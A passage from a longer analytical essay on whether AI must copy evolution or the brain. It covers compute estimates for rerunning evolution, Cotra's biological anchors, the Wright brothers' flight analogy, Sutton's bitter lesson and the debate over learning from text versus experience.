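In the same model, the earlier hard steps are equally likely to have happened at any time in the planet's 4.5 billion years. If there were seven hard steps and the last has only just happened, the chance that any of the other six happened in the six million years since our line split from the chimpanzees' is about $6 \times 6/4{,}500$, or under 1%. Shulman infers that human-level machines might arrive with little warning after machines as clever as mice or chimpanzees.

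The model can't reveal evolutionary dead ends. Perhaps the first nervous system to evolve on a planet usually becomes dominant and usually can't evolve into anything much more intelligent. Evolution would then stall on most planets, but its timing on Earth would look the same. Engineers might reach similar dead ends, although they can abandon a bad design more easily than evolution can.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under self-sampling, the evolutionary record gives perhaps moderate support to the view that intelligence was not too hard to evolve. The support is strongest for the period after neurons appeared, which is also the period most relevant to AI.

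### What it would cost to rerun evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms needs an estimate of the computation required. Shulman and Bostrom base theirs on simulating brains, because a variant can't be selected until its brain has developed, learned and acted, and simulating all that would probably take the most computation. They leave out most other parts of evolution, such as the chemistry of cells.

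The world contains about $10^{19}$ insects. Giving each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is deliberately generous, makes $10^{24}$ neurons, and they multiply by ten to cover all other animals. Simulating these $10^{25}$ neurons through a billion years in a single year means running them a billion times faster than life. If one neuron costs $c$ floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) at normal speed, the computer needs

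$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times c = 10^{34}\,c \ \text{FLOPS}$$

The cost depends on how much detail the simulation includes:

| Model of the neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Computer required (FLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | $10^{34}$ to $10^{35}$ |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | $10^{37}$ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | about $10^{40}$ |
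| Neuron divided into many compartments | about $10^{9}$ to $10^{10}$ | about $10^{43}$ to $10^{44}$ |

The published range is $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$. The top agrees with these inputs, but the bottom looks like an error. A total of $10^{31}$ would require each neuron to use only a thousandth of an operation per second, a thousand times less than the least demanding model in the paper. The range should start near $10^{34}$.

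With the corrected figure of $10^{34}$ FLOPS, the paper is right that a century of growth in computing power would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 managed $10^{16}$ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply computing power by about $10^{15}$, just reaching $10^{31}$ FLOPS. Reaching $10^{34}$ would take about 120 years.

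In 2026, a million H100 chips, roughly the scale at which the largest AI companies work, would provide about $10^{21}$ low-precision operations a second. The least demanding simulation would need ten trillion times as much. At the older rate of hardware improvement, closing the gap would take almost ninety years.

### What engineers could leave out

Natural selection is a wasteful way to look for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom describe several inefficiencies that engineers could avoid even if they used evolutionary methods:

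- Selection rewards leaving offspring, and intelligence only when it helps with that. Cleverer brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and learning has little time to pay off where animals die young.
- Much of the effort goes into unrelated contests, such as the one between immune systems and parasites.
- The same lethal mutations keep recurring, and selection makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.
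- Populations get stuck on designs that no small change can improve. An engineer could tolerate a temporary setback, or set a graded series of intelligence tests.

Gradient descent already avoids much of the waste in random mutation, because it works out a useful change to every setting at once.

Nobody knows how much engineers could save by avoiding evolution's waste. Shulman and Bostrom write that the savings "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" (factors of ten). They had no basis for a better estimate because no one had measured how much removing a given source of waste speeds up a search for general intelligence.

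Whether engineers could repeat evolution's search depends on how much computing they can save. Saving five factors of ten would still leave a requirement of $10^{29}$ to $10^{39}$ FLOPS, which is far out of reach. Saving twenty-five would leave $10^{9}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOPS, which ranges from less than a phone's computing power to that of about ten thousand H100s. The most optimistic figures already look wrong, because researchers have run evolutionary searches with much more computing power than a phone's without getting anything close to human intelligence, though the rest of the range remains open.

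The calculation may also be too low, because it covers brains but leaves out the world they live in. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, raised this problem about a later estimate of the same kind and thought the error could be many orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom had expected a simplified world, built to reward abstract reasoning, to work better than a faithful copy of nature. They rejected using robot bodies to reduce the amount of simulation, since evolution in real time might take millions of years. A purely abstract world might add little computation, while a physically exact one would make the project infeasible, and nobody has shown how much detail general intelligence needs.

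### Cotra's evolution anchor

The idea reached a wider audience through Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. TAI, or transformative AI, means AI powerful enough to change the world economy drastically. The report estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, using several biological quantities as starting points, or "anchors". The smallest anchor is the computation in one human brain from birth to about age 32, roughly $10^{24}$ operations. The middle estimates depend heavily on how long a stretch of action a model must learn from. The largest anchor is the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons.

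For that last figure Cotra assumed a typical population of $10^{21}$ animals, each computing about as much as a nematode worm:

$$10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOPS} \times 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{41}\ \text{operations}$$

The 2020 estimate is a total number of operations, whereas the table above gives speeds. Running a $10^{34}$ FLOPS computer for a year gives about $3 \times 10^{41}$ operations, so the corrected low end from 2012 agrees well with the 2020 estimate, though one counted insects and the other worms. They agree partly because both assume that neurons take little compute to simulate. With the most detailed neuron model, the total would be ten billion times higher.

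Cotra expected training to take less computation than this. She treated the anchor as close to an upper bound and gave about 90% odds that this amount or less would be enough, even with the algorithms of 2020. One reason was AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Its training took about $10^{23}$ operations, fewer than the nervous systems of the world's animals perform in a second. If engineers were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more intelligent than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. She also saw obvious ways to use less computation than evolution did. The size of a natural population depends on how many animals a habitat can feed, which is probably far more than an efficient search would need, and chance often decides which of them survive.

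The forecast as a whole put transformative AI around the 2050s, which now looks too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The actual gain was about 200%. Because of this and other, smaller underestimates, she expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She had based the 30% figure mainly on a study of image recognition, where researchers had already made the easy improvements.

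The evolution anchor had little to do with the mistake. The high and low anchors roughly cancelled out, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that dropping all of them except the human brain, with tasks lasting hours to days, barely moves the dates. (It gives the evolution anchor as $10^{45}$, but Cotra's own figure was $10^{41}$.)

AI training has used far less computation than the ceiling set by the evolution anchor. GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ operations in 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the growth in available computing, based on actual hardware use, at 3.6-fold a year, which would bring the largest runs of 2026 to about $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. That is almost fifteen orders of magnitude below the anchor, and language models had already reached olympiad-level mathematics by 2025. Engineers clearly don't need as much computation as evolution used for that, although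 the comparison somewhat favors the engineers because their models rely on human writing.

### Whether AI development resembles evolution at all

All these estimates treat evolution as a guide to how much searching engineers will have to do. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, thinks people will build AGI differently. He accepts that automatic search will play a part, but thinks it unlikely that a search will design from scratch a complete learning system whose makers don't understand how it learns, and which then goes on learning without the search. Evolution produced the human brain in this way.

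Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to source code. Learning within a lifetime then corresponds to training, and the programmers who write the code fill the role of evolution.

He argues partly from history, since people invented almost every well-known learning algorithm by hand. A practical reason for this is that automatic search works best for programs that are quick to test and too complicated to write. A program that recognises trucks in photographs fits both conditions, because it runs in a fraction of a second and has to capture a great many details about trucks. Learning algorithms fit neither condition, because they rest on a few simple principles and testing one properly can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. If every trial had to build up an understanding of the world from nothing, and took months, programmers would study each result and improve the design themselves rather than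 wait decades for a blind search to do it.

Byrnes also expects a blind search to produce slow programs. If the search has only matrix multiplication to work with and the program needs a memory, it may build a clumsy imitation of one out of multiplications, while an engineer who knew what was needed would use the memory already on the chip. He estimates the slowdown at many orders of magnitude. A critic in the essay's comments replied that developers can choose a network that suits their hardware, and expected the slowdown to be well under tenfold for any algorithm that people care about.

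Another critic cited a 2021 experiment in which an evolutionary search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the method based on the $\delta_t$ formula for surprise in the previous section. Byrnes answered that the experimenters had deliberately chosen a search space that included this method. He calculated that the search supplied at most 104 bits of information, on top of what would be thousands of lines of human-written code.

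GPT-3 was a harder case for Byrnes. It could read an unfamiliar article and then answer questions about it, so its training had already produced a modest ability to learn that nobody had designed. Byrnes replied that the model couldn't keep building on what it read without further training. The critic who challenged him on this granted that slow progress had made the fully automatic route look like it would need more computation, perhaps $10^{33}$ operations instead of $10^{28}$, but saw no reason to rule it out.

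Later developments partly support both sides. People still wrote the learning algorithms behind today's language models, as Byrnes expected. Since 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer. Many of those models have learned to check their work and try other approaches when they get stuck, although nobody programmed these behaviors in detail. The search that training performs therefore produced more of the design than the comparison with source code would suggest. That search used gradient descent, which has little in common with natural selection beyond improving things step by step.

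## What flight and the history of AI show about copying nature

Bernstein's comparison between AI and aircraft is part of an old argument. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so people who deny that AI must copy the brain can cite them as an example. Flight is a better test case than most because letters and notebooks record what its inventors borrowed from birds. AI now has about eighty years of history to examine in the same way.

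### What the Wright brothers borrowed

A bird's wing holds the bird up and drives it forward in the same stroke. Around 1800, the English engineer George Cayley proposed separating these functions, with a fixed wing for lift and another device for thrust. Wilbur and Orville Wright followed that plan, so they had dropped flapping before they built anything.

In a 1901 lecture, Wilbur Wright divided the problem of flight into wings, engine, and balance and steering. Studying birds helped most with balance. He had written to the engineer Octave Chanute that a buzzard tipped by a gust rights itself by twisting the tips of its wings. The brothers' gliders did the same, using cables to twist the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and produced more lift. Their wings were also arched in cross-section, like those of birds. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had studied storks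 and measured the lift of curved surfaces.

The early gliders lifted far less than the brothers had calculated from the formula of the day:

$$L = k\,S\,V^2\,C_L$$

Here $L$ is lift, $S$ the area of the wing, $V$ the airspeed, and $C_L$ a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The constant $k$ stands for the pressure of moving air. Engineers had long put it at 0.005 (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour), but the Wrights calculated from their own glides that it was about 0.0033, so earlier predictions of lift were about 50% too high. They then built a wind tunnel and measured $C_L$ for many miniature wings. They could not have found either number by watching birds.

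The Wright brothers used no feathers, and they designed the propeller, which no bird has, as a wing that travels in a circle. In a 1941 letter, Orville wrote that he could not think of anything they had first learned from birds. He compared learning flight from birds to learning magic by watching a magician, whose trick is visible only to those who already know it. His account is hard to reconcile with Wilbur's observations of buzzards, but the comparison is a fair warning about copying in general, because a copyist has to know which features matter.

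### Engine power and the brain's complexity

The engine mattered because level flight takes a minimum of power for each kilogram of aircraft:

$$\frac{P}{m} = \frac{g\,V}{\eta\,(L/D)}$$

$P$ is engine power, $m$ the total mass, $g$ the acceleration of gravity, $\eta$ the share of power that the propellers turn into thrust, and $L/D$ the ratio of lift to drag. With rough values for the Wrights' 1903 Flyer (a speed of 13.5 metres per second, $\eta$ of three quarters, and $L/D$ of 6), the power required is about 29 watts per kilogram, or 13 horsepower for the aircraft and its pilot. The engine gave about 12, so it had no spare power, but the Flyer stayed within a few metres of the ground, where drag is lower.

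In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used this history to attack a common argument that human-level AI must be far off because brains do many things nobody can reproduce or explain. He imagined a sceptic of the 1890s making the same case about birds, which soar for hours without flapping, steer without crashing and regrow their feathers. An optimist replies that engines need only match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, and that the details will take a few more years. Kokotajlo guessed that this ratio was the key variable before he looked at any data. His research assistant then collected figures for engines over time, which showed that engines matched bird muscle at about the time the Flyer flew.

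His explanation is that evolution produces complicated, efficient and baffling designs whether or not a simple one would do. Suppose a plain neural network ten times the size of a brain were enough for human-level AI. Brains would still look exactly as they do. In terms of probability,

$$P(\text{complex brain} \mid \text{a simple design would do}) \approx P(\text{complex brain} \mid \text{only a complex one would})$$

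so a person who observes the complexity should not change their odds between the two. Kokotajlo does leave room for better objections. A sceptic can name some property of brains and argue that AI needs it, and also that engineers won't work it out soon after their networks are large enough. Learning from little data was his example of a property for which someone might make that case.

The logic is sound, but the history supports it less neatly than the graph suggests. In 1894 the inventor Hiram Maxim's steam-driven machine lifted off its rails. It had about 360 horsepower for 3.6 tonnes, or over 70 watts per kilogram, nearly three times what the Flyer had, but Maxim had no good way to control it. Samuel Langley's 1903 aircraft had an engine more than four times as powerful as the Wrights' and crashed into the Potomac twice, the second time nine days before the Flyer succeeded. Kokotajlo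 claims that insight determined who invented the aeroplane, while engine power determined the decade in which it was invented. That fits these cases, though Maxim's less well, because his machine had enough power to lift off nine years before the Flyer.

Kokotajlo also argued that extra power makes the design problem itself easier. The formula supports this, since an aircraft with twice the power can fly with half the lift-to-drag ratio. But to illustrate the point he sketched a crude craft with rotors at its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady, and he later conceded that a low centre of gravity does not steady a craft of that kind. Small drones with four rotors had power to spare, but they still needed control, and became practical once cheap sensors and chips could correct their tilt many times a second.

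Flight is also a single case, and Kokotajlo himself called it weak evidence. Nuclear fusion suggests the opposite. Engineers chose to confine the fuel quite differently from stars, the only natural example, and after some seventy years of work they have no commercial power station. Flight may also be an easier problem than intelligence, since insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved it separately, while only one line of animals has reached human-level intelligence.

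A common and partly correct objection to the analogy is that the Wrights had a measurable goal and a theory. They could time a flight and measure its distance, and they could calculate from tests on a small wing how much a large one would lift. Researchers have no agreed way to measure general intelligence, and no formula predicts how much of it a design will produce. But the Wrights worked largely from tables of measurements, and a mathematical theory good enough to predict the lift and drag of a whole wing came some fifteen years later. Developers of language models have similar tables. They can predict quite accurately how a model's errors in guessing the next word will shrink as they add data and computing power, but they cannot predict from this whether a household robot will remember its chess game after answering the door.

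So the reply weakens the analogy as a way to forecast dates, but it gives weaker support to the claim that engineers can ignore the brain. Copying appeals most to people who cannot calculate a design, which is Yamakawa's reason for following the brain.

### Brooks's time travellers

Brooks used aircraft to make a different point in "Intelligence without Representation". In his story, researchers working on artificial flight in the 1890s travel to the 1980s and spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747. They return certain that flight is possible and try to reproduce what they saw. They make good progress on reclining seats and double-glazed windows, and they believe that success depends on working out what plastic is.

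Brooks was mocking AI researchers who studied intelligence through its most visible products, such as chess and logical argument. A passenger can see the inside of a 747 accurately and still learn almost nothing about how it flies, because whatever keeps it up is outside the cabin. Similarly, people can describe some of their reasoning but very little of how they see a chair or keep their balance.

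Later in the paper, the researchers decide that the project is too big for one team and split into specialist groups that seldom talk. The seat group builds its frames from solid steel. Someone suggests hollow tubes to save weight, but the group reasons that weight can't be a problem because such a huge aircraft obviously flew. The researchers also give up aerodynamics because none of the passengers they questioned knew anything about it. Each group could build its part well and the aircraft still wouldn't fly.

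The second lesson concerns whether general intelligence can be built by solving narrow problems one at a time. The Wrights also divided their problem, and this worked because they knew what each part required of the others. Weight, lift, drag and thrust are all forces, so they could add them up. They also flew complete gliders many times before adding an engine. The seat group had no comparable calculation to make. Dividing intelligence into vision, memory and planning is safe to the extent that researchers know what each part requires of the rest, and in 1987 they knew little about that.

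A few of the travellers, whom Brooks calls connectionists (people who study neural networks), glimpse an engine with its cover off and become obsessed with it. Brooks meant this as a joke at their expense, but nearly all advanced AI is now built on neural networks, so a partial look at the right component turned out to be very useful.

### How far each side leads

If evolved designs were always far better than engineered ones, we would have more reason to copy them. The research group AI Impacts tested this for flight in *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020). It compared two animals with a selection of machines on the distance each covers per unit of energy, and on that distance multiplied by the mass it moves.

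| Measure | Best animal | Best machine in 2020 | Solar plane added in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres per kilojoule | 100,000 to 600,000 (monarch butterfly) | 32 (a model aircraft that crossed the Atlantic) | 1,490 |
| Kilogram-metres per joule | 1.4 to 3.0 (wandering albatross) | 0.39 to 0.83 (Boeing 747-400) | 111.7 |

In the original version, which AI Impacts has since marked as out of date, animals led on both measures, by a factor of thousands on distance and two to eight on mass moved. *Flights of wonder*, a note on the finished project, concluded that "Evolution mostly won." The group then added the Airbus Zephyr S, a 75-kilogram pilotless solar plane. With the Zephyr included, machines lead by a factor of about 50 on mass moved, and the butterfly's lead on distance falls to a factor of about 200.

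The reversal comes from how the group counted energy. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides a flight of 56,000 kilometres by the energy in one full battery, although the sun recharged the battery every day. The US Army account it cites gives about 1,500 hours in the air, or 62 days. If the plane used one full charge a night, its scores drop to about 24 metres per kilojoule and 1.8 kilogram-metres per joule, before counting any sunlight that drove the propellers directly. Those figures are within the range of the albatross's scores and well short of a fiftyfold lead. The albatross and the butterfly also get energy from the wind, which nobody counted either. On the fairest reading, the best machines roughly match the best birds at moving mass, while a half-gram insect travels much further per unit of energy than anything people have built.

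Neither measure covers everything an animal does. Paul MacCready, who designed the human-powered aircraft in AI Impacts' list, noted in *Of birds, bees, and airplanes* (1987) that a monarch butterfly migrates 3,000 kilometres without outside guidance while adapting to the weather and avoiding predators. An airliner doesn't need to feed itself, heal or reproduce, so its designers could put all their effort into carrying people.

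Other comparisons are just as uneven. Commercial solar panels turn more than 20% of sunlight into electricity, while most crops store only about 1% of it, but crops build themselves. Electric motors waste less than a tenth of their energy, while muscle wastes about three quarters. The brain, however, uses less power than comparable chips. By the estimate behind Cotra's forecast, it performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second on about 20 watts. An H100 chip needs 700 watts to do roughly the same, which would make the brain about 35 times more energy-efficient.

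The AI researcher Paul Christiano compiled a broader table of evolved and engineered devices. An index to the blog Astral Codex Ten describes it, under *Nature*, as a table of how effectively nature tends to outperform humans. According to the entry *Paul Christiano*, Cotra combined the table with a looser comparison of AI programs and animals, in which DeepMind's StarCraft player came out about as impressive as a honeybee. The writer quoted there reasonably asks, "Impressive at what?" On the basis of the table and the comparison, Cotra assumed that AI would need ten times as much computation as the brain for the same ability. Given how fast computing has grown, that requirement would delay engineers by a few years but would not force them to copy nature's designs.

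### What AI took from brains and what it did not

Artificial neurons came from biology. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a nerve cell as a device that adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold, and today's networks still consist of simple units that add up weighted inputs. Convolutional networks also came from biology. In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima modeled a network on the visual cortex, with early layers that detect the same small patterns everywhere in an image.

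Reward learning came from animal psychology. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the $\delta_t$ formula for surprise in the 1980s while trying to improve on theories of conditioning. In the 1990s, neuroscientists recorded dopamine cells in monkeys and found that they fired much as the formula predicted. People understood this brain signal because AI researchers had already written down an algorithm that needed it.

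Backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all neural networks, has a weaker claim to biological origins. It works out how much each unit contributed to the final error by passing the blame backwards:

$$e_i = f'(z_i)\sum_j w_{ji}\,e_j$$

The blame $e_i$ for unit $i$ is the sum of the blame for every unit $j$ it feeds, each weighted by the connection strength $w_{ji}$, then scaled by how sensitive unit $i$ was to its own input $z_i$. A computer can look up every $w_{ji}$, but a neuron sends signals only one way along its connections and has no known way to read their strengths at the far end or run the whole network in reverse. Researchers have found that small networks still learn when fixed random numbers replace the true strengths on the way back, so brains may do something loosely similar. Engineers used the method without knowing whether brains do anything like it.

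Transformers, the networks behind language models, owe even less to brains. Google researchers designed them in 2017 for machine translation, and chose a structure that can process all the words of a sentence at once because that suits graphics chips. Their central operation, called "attention", is a weighted average that nobody copied from a neural circuit. Game-playing search doesn't resemble human thought either. The chess computer Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second.

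Convolutional networks started from an idea taken from the visual cortex, but most of what followed was ordinary engineering. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described rebuilding a 1989 convolutional network that read handwritten digits in an interview that Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). He halved the network's errors by using algorithms from the following 33 years. To reduce them further, he had to use ten times as much training data and train for much longer.

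Karpathy also compares the parts of a language model with parts of the brain. The transformer seems to him like cortex because both can learn from many kinds of input. A transformer learns patterns in sound, images or text equally well, and when surgeons reroute an animal's nerves, a brain region that normally handles one sense can learn to handle another. He likens step-by-step reasoning to the work of the prefrontal cortex, and reinforcement learning to that of the basal ganglia. He sees no clear counterpart to the hippocampus, which forms new memories, or to the amygdala. He suspects that AI will converge on an architecture something like the mind's, although nobody set out to build one. If so, the resemblance would show that the problem has few good solutions and that engineers can find them without copying. But his comparisons are impressions, and such comparisons are easy to make after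 the fact.

### The bitter lesson and the case for neuroscience

Sutton's short essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) has become the standard argument against building human insight into AI. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision first built what they knew about the subject into their systems. This helped for a while and was satisfying, but general methods that could use ever more computing power, mainly search and learning, then overtook the hand-built systems. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview by Sequoia Capital, he said people misread the essay as a case for simple algorithms. He wants sophisticated ones, as long as they improve with computation and don't depend on human input.

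Zador and colleagues argue that AI should draw more on biology. In a 2023 paper on "NeuroAI", research that joins neuroscience with AI, they proposed an *embodied Turing test*. While Turing's original test requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation, theirs requires an artificial animal to do what the living one does. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to leap between trees. They want machines that act purposefully in the physical world, cope with new situations, and use as little energy as brains do. They argue that studying how animals manage this is the quickest way to build such machines.

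The two sides are closer than they seem from their slogans. Sutton told Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there", with language "a small veneer" on top. Zador and colleagues would agree with most of that. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton called animal learning a source of inspiration and not a constraint. He would accept a learning rule taken from neuroscience if it kept improving with more computation. He rejects building in the results of learning, such as a particular way to recognise objects.

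Convolution falls between the two. It builds in the assumption that a cat in the corner of a picture looks like a cat in the middle. In 2020 Google researchers tried image recognition with a transformer, which has almost no such assumption built in. Trained on about a million images, it did worse than good convolutional networks. Trained on about 300 million, it did slightly better. The structure borrowed from the visual cortex had made up for a lack of data. This suggests that the bitter lesson is likely to hold where data and computing are plentiful, and that borrowed structure is likely to be most useful where they are scarce. They are scarce for handling objects, which is what the embodied Turing test would mostly measure.

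A complete agent may not need a physical body. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepted his demand for complete agents in real environments but proposed using operating systems and databases as the environments, since experiments there cost far less than experiments with robots. Most AI agents today work in software of that kind, and they can be useful there without matching the abilities of an animal such as a beaver.

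### Ghosts and animals

Companies that scale up language models use a great deal of computation, as Sutton's bitter lesson recommends, but he thinks they have ignored half of the lesson. Language models learn from human writing, so they improve by absorbing human knowledge, and the supply of good writing is finite. He calls them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, and expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

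Sutton's deeper objection is that language models have no goals. A language model learns to predict what a person would say next, he told Patel, whereas a model of the world has to predict what will happen next. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts, but a deployed language model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) stay the same however surprising the user's reply is. Without a goal, he argues, nothing makes one answer right and another wrong, so early training on text can't be a first approximation to anything.

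Patel pointed to the models that solve olympiad mathematics. They started from text, and reinforcement learning then gave them the goal of getting problems right. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can work out the consequences of mathematical rules without observing anything. He agreed that a system could in principle start with human knowledge and then learn from experience. In practice, he said, researchers who start with human knowledge get attached to it and lose to those who don't.

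Karpathy (2025) responded to that interview in *Animals vs Ghosts*. He agrees that humans influence language models at every stage, from the text the models imitate to the tasks engineers choose for reinforcement learning. But he doubts that anyone has the pure learning algorithm Sutton wants. People usually offer two proofs that it could exist. One is AlphaZero, which learned Go from self-play alone and beat AlphaGo, a program that had started from human games. Karpathy replies that Go is a small closed world, in essence a harder noughts and crosses. The other is animals, but he thinks they show that evolution supplies most of an animal's abilities before it has any experience. A zebra runs after its mother within an hour of birth, which it could not do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does.

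Karpathy argues that since nobody is going to rerun evolution, developers need another way to avoid starting from nothing, and that imitating internet documents, which he calls "crappy evolution", is the one that works. This produces a different kind of intelligence from an animal's, a "ghost" distilled from what people have written. Ghosts may become more like animals as developers add to them, or they may stay as different from animals as planes are from birds and be just as useful.

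He had seen the alternative fail at OpenAI. He told Patel he had worked there on an agent that was meant to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward, so it had little to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, which works much better.

Patel objected that evolution does not hand down knowledge in the way training on text does. The arithmetic supports him. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or 6.2 billion bits, which is less than a gigabyte. A brain has something like $10^{14}$ connections. Even at one bit per connection, the wiring would need about 16,000 times as much information as the whole genome holds. Genes must therefore carry rules for growing a brain and for learning, as Karpathy conceded. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*,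 Mowshowitz replied that evolution still supplies a lot of knowledge, or the seeds of it, in very few bits. The zebra is good evidence for that. Both can be right, since a compact rule can produce a lot of specific behaviour. But pretraining (the first, long stage of training on text) is then a loose match for evolution, because it fills in billions of particular values and leaves the learning rule as the engineers wrote it.

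### Sutton's attempt to do without text

In 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's AI company, and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the lab aims to build intelligence that comes from experience instead of large data sets and needs much less computing power. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton as saying that current deep learning is "weak and inefficient" and needs new ideas at the foundations.

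In the Sequoia interview, Oak Lab's two founders explained that a network can't keep learning all its life if it adjusts all its weights after each new experience, because it overwrites what it knew before. Their remedy is to give each weight its own rate of change, which the system also learns, so that most of the network barely changes when something new happens. The network also keeps adding new units with random connections, which ordinary training then strengthens or lets fade. Sutton calls this process of adding units "generate and test". It is closer to natural selection than to any known circuit in the brain, so Oak Lab is copying a little of evolution's process, rather than one of its designs, inside a single learner.

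Part of the plan has no precedent in animals. Sutton expects owners of intelligent robots to copy a trained one and let each copy keep learning, so only the first has to learn from scratch. The founders also want a trillion-parameter network that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as the brain uses. Javed admits this is impossible with present hardware, and they are counting on a hundredfold improvement in efficiency within about ten years. Oak Lab has a research programme and some published algorithms, but it has not yet shown a broad system that learned from experience alone.

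In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel took a position between the two. He compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but did not lead civilisation into a dead end. Human text could likewise take AI to the point where it can learn from experience. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that follow Sutton's approach.

### Whether text carries evolution's results

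Language models learn from text written by people with evolved eyes and hands, so they may have copied what evolution produced without copying its design. If that explains their capability, they are poor evidence that engineers can do without what evolution achieved, but they are still strong evidence that AI need not copy the brain's wiring.

However, much of what text contains is too recent for evolution to have produced. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* roughly estimates how much faster culture gathers information than genes do. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it does so about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while natural selection acts once. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the shared culture, culture gathers information about 100,000 times faster. The figures are guesses, and an update in a brain is not the same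 thing as a round of selection. But algebra, contract law and the rules of chess are plainly human discoveries, and a model that learns them from books is learning them as schoolchildren do.

People can't write down how their older abilities work. Sutton's example is pronunciation. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris but not how to move its tongue, and the right movements for one mouth would be wrong for another. Written text contains almost none of this knowledge, so robot companies record the movements as people steer robots through a task, which is another way of using evolved skill without understanding it.

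Engineers can't borrow a skill from people if no person has it. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does. No one can demonstrate this or describe it from experience. Engineers could build a simulator if they already knew a good deal about echoes. Otherwise, they would have to study the bat or let the drone fly and learn from its own mistakes.

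## Whether separately solved parts can be joined

Even if engineers could build every skill on their list, they would still have to make the skills work together. Some writers think this is most of the problem, while others expect a large enough collection of skills to supply whatever else general intelligence requires.

### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation in the 1950s and lost faith in it. In 1960 he published a sentence that he thought no program would translate correctly: "The box was in the pen." In a story about a child looking for a toy box, a reader knows that the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A program could not have gotten that knowledge from a bigger dictionary or better grammar rules.

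According to Mitchell, Bar-Hillel also coined the term "first-step fallacy", which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus then applied to AI as a whole. Mitchell found the fallacy in claims that Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and GPT-3 were each a step towards something much more general.

Dreyfus and Mitchell both think that people who reason this way overlook common sense. In the 1980s, companies built "expert systems", programs that followed rules taken from interviews with human specialists. The programs often failed in new situations because the specialists had relied on everyday knowledge they never thought to mention, and adding more rules did not fix this.

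The three "first steps" have turned out differently from one another. Deep Blue's methods led to better chess programs and little else. GPT-3's successors can do a far wider range of tasks, and they translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly although nobody wrote them a rule about boxes and pens. An advance can therefore be a step towards general intelligence, but it is a mistake to assume so before seeing where it leads. GPT-3 was an unusual first step because its developers had trained it on text about almost everything instead of solving one problem.

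### Brooks on parts and interfaces

In "Intelligence without Representation", Brooks argued that human intelligence was too complex and too poorly understood for researchers to divide it into the right pieces. Even if they found the right pieces, he added, they would not know the right interfaces between them, meaning what one piece should pass to another and in what form.

The household robot plays chess badly even though its vision program and chess engine both meet their specifications, because the interface between them is inadequate. The vision program sends the engine a list of 32 pieces and their squares. If it identifies each piece correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, the whole list is right only $0.99^{32} \approx 72\%$ of the time. The program may have given a bishop and a pawn similar probabilities, but the list doesn't include probabilities, so the engine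 treats the guess as fact. The engine could correct most of these errors, since it can compute which positions can follow from the last move, but nobody designed it to send information back to the vision program.

Brooks thought AI researchers had hidden the difficulty of joining separately solved parts by doing some of the work themselves. Planning programs of the time solved puzzles about a hungry person, a chair and a banana out of reach. Their programmers described the scene in a few symbols, including the fact that a person can stand on a chair. A child shown a photograph has to pick out those facts from everything else in the room, and Brooks considered this the hard part. Vision researchers who tried to supply such symbols were therefore building for an interface that no one had tested in a working creature.

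Brooks's own robots divided the work by activity. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, a second made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer ran from sensors to motors, and Brooks got it working before he added the next. The layers exchanged only a few simple signals, which left little room for mistakes in the connections between them. But nobody has added enough layers in this way to build a system that can do anything like play chess or hold a conversation.

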